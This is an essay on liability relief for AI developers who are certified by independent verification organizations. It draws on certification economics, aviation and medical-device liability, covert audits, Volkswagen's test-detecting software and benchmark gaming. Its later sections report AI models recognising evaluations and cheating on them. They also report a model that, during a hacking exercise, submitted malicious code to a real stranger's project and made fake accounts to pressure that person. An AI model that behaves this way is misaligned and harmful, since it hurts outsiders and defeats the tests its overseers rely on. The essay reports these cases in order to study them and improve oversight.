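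The best amount of liability relief depends on the product's value. Complete immunity is best if even a dangerous version, sold without precautions, would do more good than harm. Otherwise the law should reduce damages without eliminating them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that immunity might suit vaccines and some other medicines but not airplanes.

The result depends on three assumptions: courts make mistakes, the public benefits more from new products than their makers do, and the government can't subsidize those makers. If companies captured the full value of their products, ordinary strict liability would produce the right precautions and the right number of products. The model also leaves out firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. A supporter of relief for AI developers could use this argument, but would need evidence that lawsuits are keeping valuable and reasonably safe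 products off the market. The California findings about encouraging investment contain a similar claim but no measurements to support it.

### Which companies would apply

The regulator in Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model classifies every company, and liability relief helps only if enough of the companies it classifies as safe are safe. In a voluntary scheme, companies decide whether to apply, and the riskier ones may have more to gain from applying, a problem economists call adverse selection.

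Another rich developer might have a product that is twice as likely to cause the accident at every level of precaution. Under full liability it would choose the extra precautions at an expected cost of $6.5 million, so an immunity certificate costing $1 million would save it $5.5 million, compared with $3.5 million for the first rich developer. If testing, fees and disclosure added $4 million to the certificate's price, only the developer with the more dangerous product would apply.

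A certifier's mistakes also do more damage when a larger share of applicants are unsafe. Suppose a certifier misclassifies 10% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones. If 50 of 100 applicants are safe, it passes 45 safe products and 5 unsafe ones, so 90% of the products it certifies are safe. If only 20 are safe, it passes 18 safe products and 8 unsafe ones, and the share falls to 69%, even though the certifier is as accurate as before.

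This outcome depends on developers knowing their own risks better than the certifier does, and on all of them finding the test about equally easy. A test that measures actual danger, or that careless developers find expensive to pass, could attract safer developers instead.

Even when products are equally risky, the firm that gains most from relief in the main example is the one that becomes less careful. Immunity is worth $3.5 million to the rich firm, which becomes less careful, and $200,000 to the poor firm, which becomes more careful. If the certification fee were between those amounts, only the rich firm would apply, and the scheme would make its product more dangerous.

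### Choosing a sympathetic certifier

Applicants may also be able to choose their certifier. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes a sponsor that wants users to adopt its idea or product. The sponsor chooses among certifiers that differ in how much they favor its interests over quality for users. The chosen certifier examines the product, and users then decide whether to adopt it.

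The sponsor would like a sympathetic certifier but has to choose one credible enough to persuade users. When few certifiers are available, it may have to make more concessions to users than it would like. Lerner and Tirole find that, because users already constrain the sponsor's choice of certifier, regulating that choice can make society worse off.

Liability relief weakens the pressure on developers to choose a certifier that customers trust. A certificate that brings immunity saves the rich firm $3.5 million even if no patient or hospital believes it. Every approved certifier offers the same legal benefit, so a developer has reason to pick the one with the weakest requirements. Customers' opinions still matter to some extent, and a developer with a reputation to protect might choose a strict certifier anyway. But Lerner and Tirole's reassuring results about private choice of certifiers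 don't carry over to a scheme in which the law rewards every certificate equally.

A developer that fails with one certifier might try again. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) finds that expectations about these repeat attempts can be self-fulfilling. If people think a certifier is lenient, a rejection suggests that the product is very poor, and trying again is pointless. Rejection by a certifier thought to be strict carries less stigma, so a second attempt makes sense. A regulator therefore can't treat a lack of repeat applications as proof that certifiers are strict.

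Certification can still give producers a reason to make better products if buyers take it into account. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) shows this, and also shows that a pass-or-fail certificate is the best design under standard assumptions. The important choice is then where to set the pass mark. If the immunity certificate in the main example had required the extra precautions, the rich firm would have kept taking them, but the poor firm wouldn't have applied.

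### Regulatory markets

The IVO bills resemble an older proposal that relies on private examiners without offering liability relief. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry lacks the democratic authority to decide which risks are acceptable. They would have government set the outcomes, such as a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Those regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, including AI tools that monitor other AI systems.

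Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, so careless companies couldn't opt out as they can under the state bills. Companies could still shop for a lenient regulator, so the proposal relies on government to audit the regulators against the required outcomes. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, distinguishes the scheme from self-regulation by this government control over outcomes.

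The design therefore depends on whether government can measure those outcomes, which is feasible for common events such as wrong doses but much harder for rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator oversees 50 developers that each have a 2% chance of a $100 million accident, and a lax one oversees 50 that each have a 4% chance. The strict regulator has a 26% chance of seeing two or more accidents, and the lax one has a 40% chance of seeing one or none. Government could easily revoke the wrong license. For rare accidents, it would have to examine the regulators' methods as well as their results, which requires some of the expertise that the design assumes it lacks. Hadfield and Clark themselves say that regulatory markets will not work in all circumstances.

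The way private regulators are paid can also weaken their oversight. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2023) simulated markets for private regulators to see which government payments would keep them effective. It compared a bounty, paid only when a regulator catches unsafe behavior, with a "vigilant incentive", paid unless the regulator fails to detect unsafe behavior. Bounties made the simulated market unstable. A regulator that depends on them earns nothing once companies behave safely, so it has little reason to keep looking. Vigilant incentives worked better because regulators could earn a steady income by remaining able to catch violations, and companies in the model behaved more safely when they expected to be caught.

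Bova and colleagues also found that the payments should be generous only when the potential harm to outsiders is large, since generous payments can lead to overregulation. Their results depend on regulators being good enough at detecting unsafe systems, companies responding to the risk of detection, and the government monitoring how the market is working.

A vigilant incentive has to penalize a certifier for missing a problem, and California's ban on result-based fees does not. Ohio's threat to revoke an IVO's license comes closer, but the penalty comes only after someone has been hurt and the attorney general has traced the injury to the product. To catch careless certifiers earlier, a government would have to recheck some of their work itself, as the organizers of an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

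## Accidents and innovation after laws reduced liability

To test directly whether liability relief makes certified products safer, researchers would need a scheme that offered such relief, along with good injury records from before and after it began. The closest cases economists have studied are changes in American law covering small aircraft and medical devices. Each case differs from the AI bills in ways that affect how well its results apply to them.

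### Small aircraft after 1994

By the early 1990s, American makers of small aircraft faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small aircraft, and Piper had gone bankrupt. Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which ended most product liability claims against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane was 18 years old. Makers did not have to pass any new check to qualify.

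Accidents usually depend on how careful both the maker and the user are, and a change in liability can affect both at once. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the aviation law to study users separately. A plane that turned 18 in 1996 had left the factory in 1978, so its maker could not redesign it in response to the law. But its owner could no longer expect compensation from the maker after a crash, so the owner had more reason to avoid one.

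Helland and Tabarrok made two comparisons using US registry and accident records from 1982 to 2003, allowing in both for a plane's model, its year of manufacture and the ordinary effects of age. They first measured how accidents among planes over 18 years old changed relative to those among younger planes when the law took effect. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from roughly 7.4 to 6.6 per 1,000 planes. They then used only later years to compare planes before and after they turned 18, and found that the chance fell by almost 12%. As a check, they reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, and found no drop. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15%, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

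Owners and pilots did seem to become more careful. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying fell by about two-thirds from an already low level. Night accidents are nearly twice as likely to be fatal as daytime ones. Data on other precautions exist only for planes that had accidents, and those planes may not be typical. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since these could happen to careful and careless pilots alike. In those accidents, pilots of older planes became more likely to have worn seat belts and filed flight plans, and their planes were more likely to have been inspected within the past year.

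The study is better evidence that accidents fell than that the law saved lives. Helland and Tabarrok estimated that an 11% drop would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest. When they separated accidents by severity, only minor ones fell. Minor accidents were just 12% of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce the overall drop, which Helland and Tabarrok considered implausible. In the version published in 2012, they put the overall drop at 13.6%. They also found that major accidents not involving mechanical failure fell, according to Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Part of the improvement came from people flying less, which is itself a drawback.

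The owner of a small plane can decide when to fly it, pay for inspections and retire it. Federal rules on inspections and pilot reviews also stayed in force. A patient using the AI care assistant from the earlier examples has much less control because she can't inspect the model and may not know enough to question a dose. Helland and Tabarrok warn that consumers of other products might not take more care when liability is reduced.

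The study also treats the maker's contribution to safety as fixed, but an AI developer can change its product every week, and reduced liability could weaken its incentive to fix errors. The assumption is a better fit for an old model that anyone can download and its developer can't recall, which is more like a 20-year-old Cessna.

### Did relief bring safer planes back to the market?

Liability may have made flying more dangerous by raising the price of new planes. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, reducing sales of new planes by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt planes, which have more accidents.

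The small-plane industry's decline reversed after the 1994 law, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report from the audit agency that serves Congress. Cessna and Beech started building small planes again. This is evidence for Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument that fear of lawsuits can keep valuable products off the market.

It is less clear whether this made the planes themselves more reliable. *Study finds equipment failures continue driving GA fatal accidents* (Wood, 2025) describes research by Douglas Boyd and Linfeng Jin, who found that the rate of fatal accidents caused by mechanical failure did not change over more than 30 years. They did not set out to test the 1994 law, and other changes could have hidden its effects, but their finding gives no sign that reduced liability made equipment much better or much worse.

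For AI, the argument about new products depends on whether they replace something more dangerous. If the care assistant replaced a relative's guesses about medicines, keeping it off the market could cause overdoses. But if it replaced a pharmacist's advice, reducing liability could cause more overdoses by bringing the assistant to market sooner.

### Protecting the suppliers of medical implants

Liability can also affect companies that supply materials for a risky product. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants and could afford to pay. At about the same time, silicone suppliers faced many lawsuits over breast implants. Large suppliers began to leave the implant market because it brought in too little of their revenue to justify the risk.

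Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on inventions by comparing US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the scandals could have affected those directly. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. American firms reduced their patenting more than foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall, probably because they had many other customers.

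Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998 to persuade suppliers to return. Under the law, a supplier can ask a court to dismiss it early from a case if it had no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and its material was not defective. Over the next 18 years, suppliers invoked the law in five cases and won them all.

Implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the 1998 law passed. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the law worked. Implant makers had also found other materials and suppliers and had promised to cover suppliers' legal costs, which could explain part of the recovery. The evidence that liability can discourage invention, which comes from the decline after 1990, is therefore stronger than the evidence that the law fixed the problem.

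Neither finding shows what happened to patients' safety. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but their estimate does not fully count injuries those devices might have caused. Their earlier research found that medical device patents declined in states that reduced doctors' malpractice liability. Liability can encourage invention when companies expect doctors who are worried about being sued to buy safer products.

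Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw in the same way. The danger is greatest when a large company supplies many small ones that could go bankrupt, and when nobody can predict the harm well enough to divide the risk by contract. Suppose a startup built the care assistant on a large developer's general-purpose model. If patients could collect damages only from the developer, it might stop serving medical startups, including careful ones.

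The comparison is limited because a model developer's training choices could affect the assistant's doses much more than a polymer supplier affects the design of a jaw joint. The 1998 law also left implant makers liable, and the FDA continued to regulate their products. This example therefore supports protecting a supplier that has little control over the final product, but it provides much less evidence about protecting the company that designs the product, as the Ohio and Minnesota bills would.

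### Federal approval as a shield for medical devices

Medical device rules are closer to the AI bills, because the legal protection depends on an official examination. The riskiest devices generally need the FDA's premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Most moderate-risk devices take a lighter route, called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

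In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held by 8 to 1 that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, these include claims of strict liability and of negligent design, testing or labeling. The claims fail if they would impose requirements that differ from or add to the FDA's. A patient can still bring a state claim that matches the federal requirements. Devices that took the 510(k) route did not receive this protection.

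Makers of the riskiest devices needed approval regardless of the ruling, so *Riegel* gave them no new reason to seek an examination. It mainly removed the threat of liability for failing to do more than the FDA required. In the economic models, losing that threat would tend to make wealthy companies less careful if they had previously gone beyond the minimum. Research on the ruling has measured its effects on lawsuits and product launches more directly than its effects on patients.

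*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after *Riegel*, approvals increased in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones. Gentry and McMichael interpret this as manufacturers responding to their new immunity. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which is consistent with the ruling shifting liability from manufacturers to doctors. But a high-risk device can save more lives than it takes, so an increase in approvals does not show that patients were worse off.

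*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. It confirmed that litigation over fully approved devices fell after *Riegel*, compared with litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices. New devices that companies launched while facing mass lawsuits led to fewer reports of problems than those launched before the lawsuits, and a smaller share of the reports involved deaths or injuries. The improvement was even larger for devices launched after the lawsuits ended.

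The companies also filed proportionately more patents related to safety while the lawsuits continued. But a company facing lawsuits over a type of device became about 40% less likely to seek permission for a new device of that type. Litigation lasted about seven years on average, and launches recovered after it ended. Companies may have delayed safer designs partly because a plaintiff could use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective.

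If lawsuits lead companies to make safer devices, and *Riegel* reduced lawsuits, the ruling may have made later devices less safe than they would otherwise have been. Galasso and Luo did not test this directly. They had no data on how many patients used each device, so lower use could explain some of the fall in reports. Doctors might also have avoided giving the newer devices to their sickest patients. The research is a reason to worry about immunity, but it doesn't show how many injuries *Riegel* caused or prevented.

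Galasso and Luo also found that lawsuits depend on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Public reports of problems made lawsuits more likely, but additional hidden reports did not. For the same reason, an AI developer might face little pressure from the courts if only its certifier knew about its product's failures, even if its legal liability were unchanged.

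### When devices lost their legal protection

Other FDA decisions allow a test of the opposite change, an increase in liability. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studied device types that the agency moved into less strict categories. When the FDA moved a low-risk type, such as ventilator tubing, from Class II to Class I, manufacturers no longer had to submit new products for review. They also lost a defense based on having complied with that review, which left them more exposed to lawsuits.

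Rogers compared these devices with similar ones that the FDA had not reclassified at the time. Hospitalizations linked to the reclassified devices fell by 61% to 71%. Deaths may also have fallen, but they were already so rare that the estimate is uncertain. A company's patents for a type of device became roughly twice as likely to emphasize safety.

The fall in injuries does not by itself show that liability was responsible, because easier entry for new competitors could also have changed the products. Two comparisons support the liability explanation. Safety improved more among large companies than among small ones, which have less to lose in court. And when the FDA relaxed the rules in 2015 for devices that already lacked the legal defense, safety did not detectably change.

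Rogers also studied devices that moved from the strictest category, Class III, to Class II. These devices no longer needed full premarket approval, but manufacturers kept much of their legal protection. Serious injuries did not change consistently across the comparisons, although Rogers's preferred estimate suggested that hospitalizations increased.

These results are the best evidence from medical devices that legal exposure makes large manufacturers more careful. They do not fully isolate the effect of liability, because the FDA changed its review requirements at the same time. The Supreme Court also refused in 1996 to block several claims over a 510(k) device, so some manufacturers might have lost part of their protection without any action by the FDA.

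The results also don't show that lawsuits could replace examinations of new AI products. The FDA chose to relax its rules for devices whose risks it understood well, and manufacturers still had to report serious injuries. Doctors and hospitals could also notice problems and stop using a device. Rogers found better safety results for older types of device. For moves from Class II to Class I, the estimated effect on safety became favorable only once a type had been in use for about 63 years.

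AI developers have had far less time to learn how their products fail. The finding about large companies may apply more readily to the wealthiest developers.

### Anti-terrorism products and data breaches

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is closer to the AI bills in another way, because sellers of anti-terrorism technology choose whether to apply for its protection. The best-known attempt to use it followed the 2017 mass shooting at a concert in Las Vegas. In 2018 MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel from which the gunman fired, sued more than 1,000 victims, asking federal courts to rule that the Act barred their claims against the company. MGM argued that the Act protected it because the concert's security company held a certification under the Act.

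MGM settled the following year for up to $800 million, so the courts never decided whether its argument was right. The case shows that a certificate can matter in a dispute with a company that does not hold it, as it could have under the March 2025 version of SB 813.

We cannot tell from the settlement whether certification improved security at the concert. The Act's broader effect on safety would also be hard to measure, because terrorist attacks are rare and the attacks that a product deterred are hard to count. Even a long period without an attack at certified venues would be weak evidence that their security was better.

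Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act limits liability for a more common kind of harm, data breaches. A business sued over a breach has an affirmative defense against certain negligence and other tort claims if it had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The business does not need a certificate in advance, but it has to prove in court that its program qualified. This gives an injured customer more opportunity to challenge the business's precautions than Ohio's HB 628 would give a patient harmed by a verified AI product.

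Because data breaches are common, researchers could compare their frequency in Ohio and similar states before and after 2018. They would need to account for companies that operate nationally and can still face claims in other states, and to separate actual breaches from reported ones, since better security can help a company notice more intrusions. The comparison would be more relevant to AI than the evidence from pilots, because customers have little control over a company's security, just as patients have little control over an AI model. But it would test a reward for following a standard without an outside certifier, so it could not show whether certifiers paid by developers would do their job well.

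## Covert tests and field experiments on certifiers

Injury records are weak evidence of how well a certifier works, because a safe product can pass a careless examination. A more direct test is to submit a product with known faults and see whether the certifier passes it. Investigators have done this with household appliances and a shopping website. In India, economists changed who chose and paid pollution auditors to see whether the auditors would report more honestly.

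All of these studies are about gaming, which means passing a test without having the quality it is meant to measure. A company can game a test by lying, by finding an examiner who won't look closely, or by building a product that behaves well only during the test.

### Invented products at Energy Star

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. In 2010 it was valuable to manufacturers because federal agencies favored labeled products and many states gave rebates to people who bought them. For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators created four fake manufacturers, each with little more than a website, a rented mailbox and a cell phone. All four became official partners within two weeks. The investigators then sought certification for 20 products that did not exist. The program certified 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation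 ended.

One certified product was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials said probably nobody had read its description, because an automated system flagged products for human review only when their energy figures looked unusual. The program also approved an air cleaner whose photograph showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater. Staff questioned a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any rival, but they accepted an email in which the fake company repeated its claim.

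Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an outside body, and outside testing helped only when someone confirmed that it had taken place. The program rejected a fan because the designated testing organization had no record of it, and a light bulb because it lacked certification from an accredited laboratory. The air cleaner was supposed to meet a laboratory's ozone standard, but officials accepted the company's claim without contacting the laboratory. The fourth product received no answer.

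GAO chose its products to probe particular controls, gave them figures that met the criteria on paper, and did not examine checks made after products went on sale. Its results therefore don't show that three-quarters of real Energy Star products wasted energy. Competitors sometimes tested each other's appliances and reported false claims, but they couldn't test GAO's clock because it didn't exist.

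The program then revamped its standards and certification process, as the trade journalist Wendt described in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. The agencies stopped automatic approvals in 2010 and began to require laboratory reports. From 2011, an independent body had to certify each product before it could carry the label, and these bodies had to retest some labeled products every year. The covert test doesn't fully explain these changes, since the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already announced plans for outside testing in December 2009.

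Under the reform, manufacturers pay outside certifiers instead of certifying their own products. That makes it harder to get a label for an imaginary product, but it creates the conflict of interest that also concerns critics of the AI bills.

### A shop website with known flaws

Payment card companies require online shops to meet a security standard. Many shops show that they meet it partly by passing an automated scan, which they buy from a company approved by the industry's standards council. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman and colleagues built a shop website to which they could add any of 35 security flaws, then tested six scanning services on it. None fully followed the council's guidelines, and services certified the site while it still had major flaws.

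The researchers also examined 1,203 real shopping websites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have prevented certification.

Six scanners are a small sample, and the study looked at violations rather than thefts of card numbers, so it doesn't show whether certification reduced thefts. But the researchers planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what a competent scan should have found. Someone reviewing an ordinary certificate rarely knows this.

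An AI regulator could use the same method. Before approving an IVO, California's Government Operations Agency could send it a version of the care assistant that recommends ten times the prescribed dose of a blood thinner in one conversation out of 50. An IVO that missed this flaw would be a poor choice to examine real medical products, even if its paperwork was good.

Neither study shows why the examiners failed. Energy Star's staff gained nothing from approving a gasoline-powered clock, so a hurried, low-budget process was probably enough to explain the mistake. The scanning companies had a reason to please their clients, but the cause may instead have been poor software. To measure the effect of the conflict of interest, researchers had to change who hired the examiner while keeping the rest of the job similar.

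### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

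Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once for the selected factories:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a fixed rate.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

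The engineers also measured pollution at some factories under the old system and found that auditors there tended to report readings just below the legal limit, regardless of actual emissions. For particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, the auditors reported only 7% of factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59% over it.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate reports.

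This experiment is the strongest evidence available that how an examiner is hired can affect the harm a company causes. Random selection makes it unlikely that the two groups of factories differed much at the start, so a selection effect is a poor explanation for the results. Differences in the auditors' skill are also a poor explanation, because some auditors worked for factories in both groups and reported more honestly where the new rules applied.

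The trial could not show which change was responsible, because every factory in the new system received the whole package. An auditor might have become more honest because the factory could no longer dismiss him, because it no longer paid his fee, or because an engineer might check his work. Only the accuracy bonus started at a different time, and comparing the two years could confuse its effect with that of the auditors' growing experience with the new system. To separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks properly, the researchers would have needed eight groups, one for each combination. Each group would have had about 59 factories, which might have been too few to detect anything but large effects.

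Back-checks seem to be the most necessary part, because an auditor with a fixed fee and no fear of losing the client can still save money by staying home and inventing the readings. Back-checks with a large enough penalty might work even when companies choose and pay their own auditors, but the trial did not test that arrangement.

The AI bills include little of the package of audit reforms tested in Gujarat. California's bill would let developers choose and pay their own independent verification organizations (IVOs), and Ohio's does not require the state to repeat an IVO's tests. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015.

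AI is also harder to audit than smokestack emissions. If an engineer rechecking a smokestack measures three times as much dust as the auditor reported, one of them is probably wrong. But two honest independent verification organizations (IVOs) could disagree about whether an AI model is safe because they asked it different questions. Back-checks, in which a second examiner repeats the audit, work best when the certified standard specifies something both examiners can measure in the same way, such as how often an AI care assistant's advice departs from the prescription.

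### How Volkswagen's cars recognized the test

An honest examiner can still get the wrong answer if the product behaves differently during the examination. From the 2009 model year until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test from information such as the car's speed, steering wheel position, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds.

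During a test, the software turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including roughly half a million in the United States.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, hired researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars under ordinary driving conditions. They found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit on the road and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed when tested on rollers in a California government laboratory.

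The researchers published their results in May 2014, but they had not found the software and could not explain why the cars polluted so much. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall that fixed little. It admitted the deception more than a year later, in September 2015, and only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

More frequent laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed each one. The EPA responded by telling carmakers that it might test their vehicles under unannounced driving conditions, and the European Union added road tests to its approval process in 2017.

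Under Ohio's HB 628, an injured person could overcome a certified company's protection by proving deliberate deception like Volkswagen's. Road measurements alone might not meet the bill's high standard of proof, because they show that a product behaves differently in use without showing that anyone intended the difference.

### Choosing which AI results to publish

AI developers usually publish their models' scores on standard tests called benchmarks. IVOs could easily rely on similar tests to certify AI products, so the ways developers have obtained flattering scores are relevant here.

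One method is to take a test many times and publish only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data covering two million of these votes and 243 models, and found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and withhold any scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

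Testing many versions and keeping the highest score can raise the result through luck alone. If 27 versions are equally good and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Repeated attempts could distort a pass-or-fail certificate even more. If an IVO wrongly passes an unsafe care assistant 10% of the time, and its errors on different versions are independent, a developer that submits 27 unsafe versions has a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

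Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the test. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment measured the potential gain and doesn't prove that any company trained its models this way. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena. The paper's main recommendation was that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions.

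The tested model may also differ from the one customers receive. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. A product certificate would likewise be misleading if the developer sent the IVO one version and sold another.

Evidence also suggests that such practices have not distorted benchmarks very much overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading developers had reported with their estimated abilities on other benchmarks. If developers were widely tuning their models to the tests they advertise, the first set of estimates should have been higher, but there was no statistically significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring about general score inflation,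 but an average across many models could hide serious gaming by one developer.

Outsiders often can't check an individual case. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 pairs of models and benchmarks and found that 98.2% had results from only one party. Developers can also report safety results selectively. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that some developers give results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users got around the safeguards.

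### AI models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but an AI model can learn to detect one without anyone intending it, because its training includes many examples of tests and ordinary conversations.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

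These figures show how well models can recognize a test when asked, but models mention the possibility much less often on their own. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) searched the reasoning that models write before answering and found that the rate of such remarks stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their figures can't be compared precisely. Li and colleagues treat written remarks as a lower bound on recognition because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

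A model's ability to recognize a test matters to a certifier only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one team that trained a model to act differently when it recognized a test, and another that found models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. An IVO whose income depended on issuing certificates would find it harder to decline.

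The most detailed recent findings come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

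In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how often they would attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in at most 8% of runs. Three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 had rates of 1% or less.

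The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their safety, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the fall came from safer models and how much from models better at spotting the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a safety test in only 2% of runs.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may have attacked because it believed nobody could get hurt, in which case the 32% attack rate would overstate how often it would attack in reality. But a certifier shouldn't dismiss such behavior, because in the July incident Mythos 5 also treated its targets as simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

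The researchers also found that asking a model about its conduct is a poor substitute for watching it. They recreated the July incident without internet access and gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, the model usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, so an IVO that only interviewed it would have heard mostly right answers. But the model continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

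Models also break the rules of tests to score better. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for cheating in the institute's own hacking exercises attempted it at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for solutions. When asked later, the models described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. The measured rates are minimums, because the automated monitor may have missed some cheating. Such cheating makes a model seem more capable than it is. A care assistant could pass a test of medical knowledge by finding the answer key online, and then give a patient the wrong dose.

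These findings show a gap in the Ohio bill, which penalizes developers for hiding known weaknesses. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and neither the developer nor the IVO has noticed, the penalty would not apply because nobody has hidden a known weakness. The patient would face the same strong presumption against her claim as if the test had been accurate.

### Secret tests, random re-checks and field data

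No single defense works against every kind of gaming, as applying three common ones to the cases above makes clear.

| Problem | Secret tests | Random re-checks | Field data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner invents results | Little help | Effective if someone independent does them | Effective if someone independent collects it |
| Developer tunes the product to known questions | Effective until the questions leak | Effective only with new questions | Effective |
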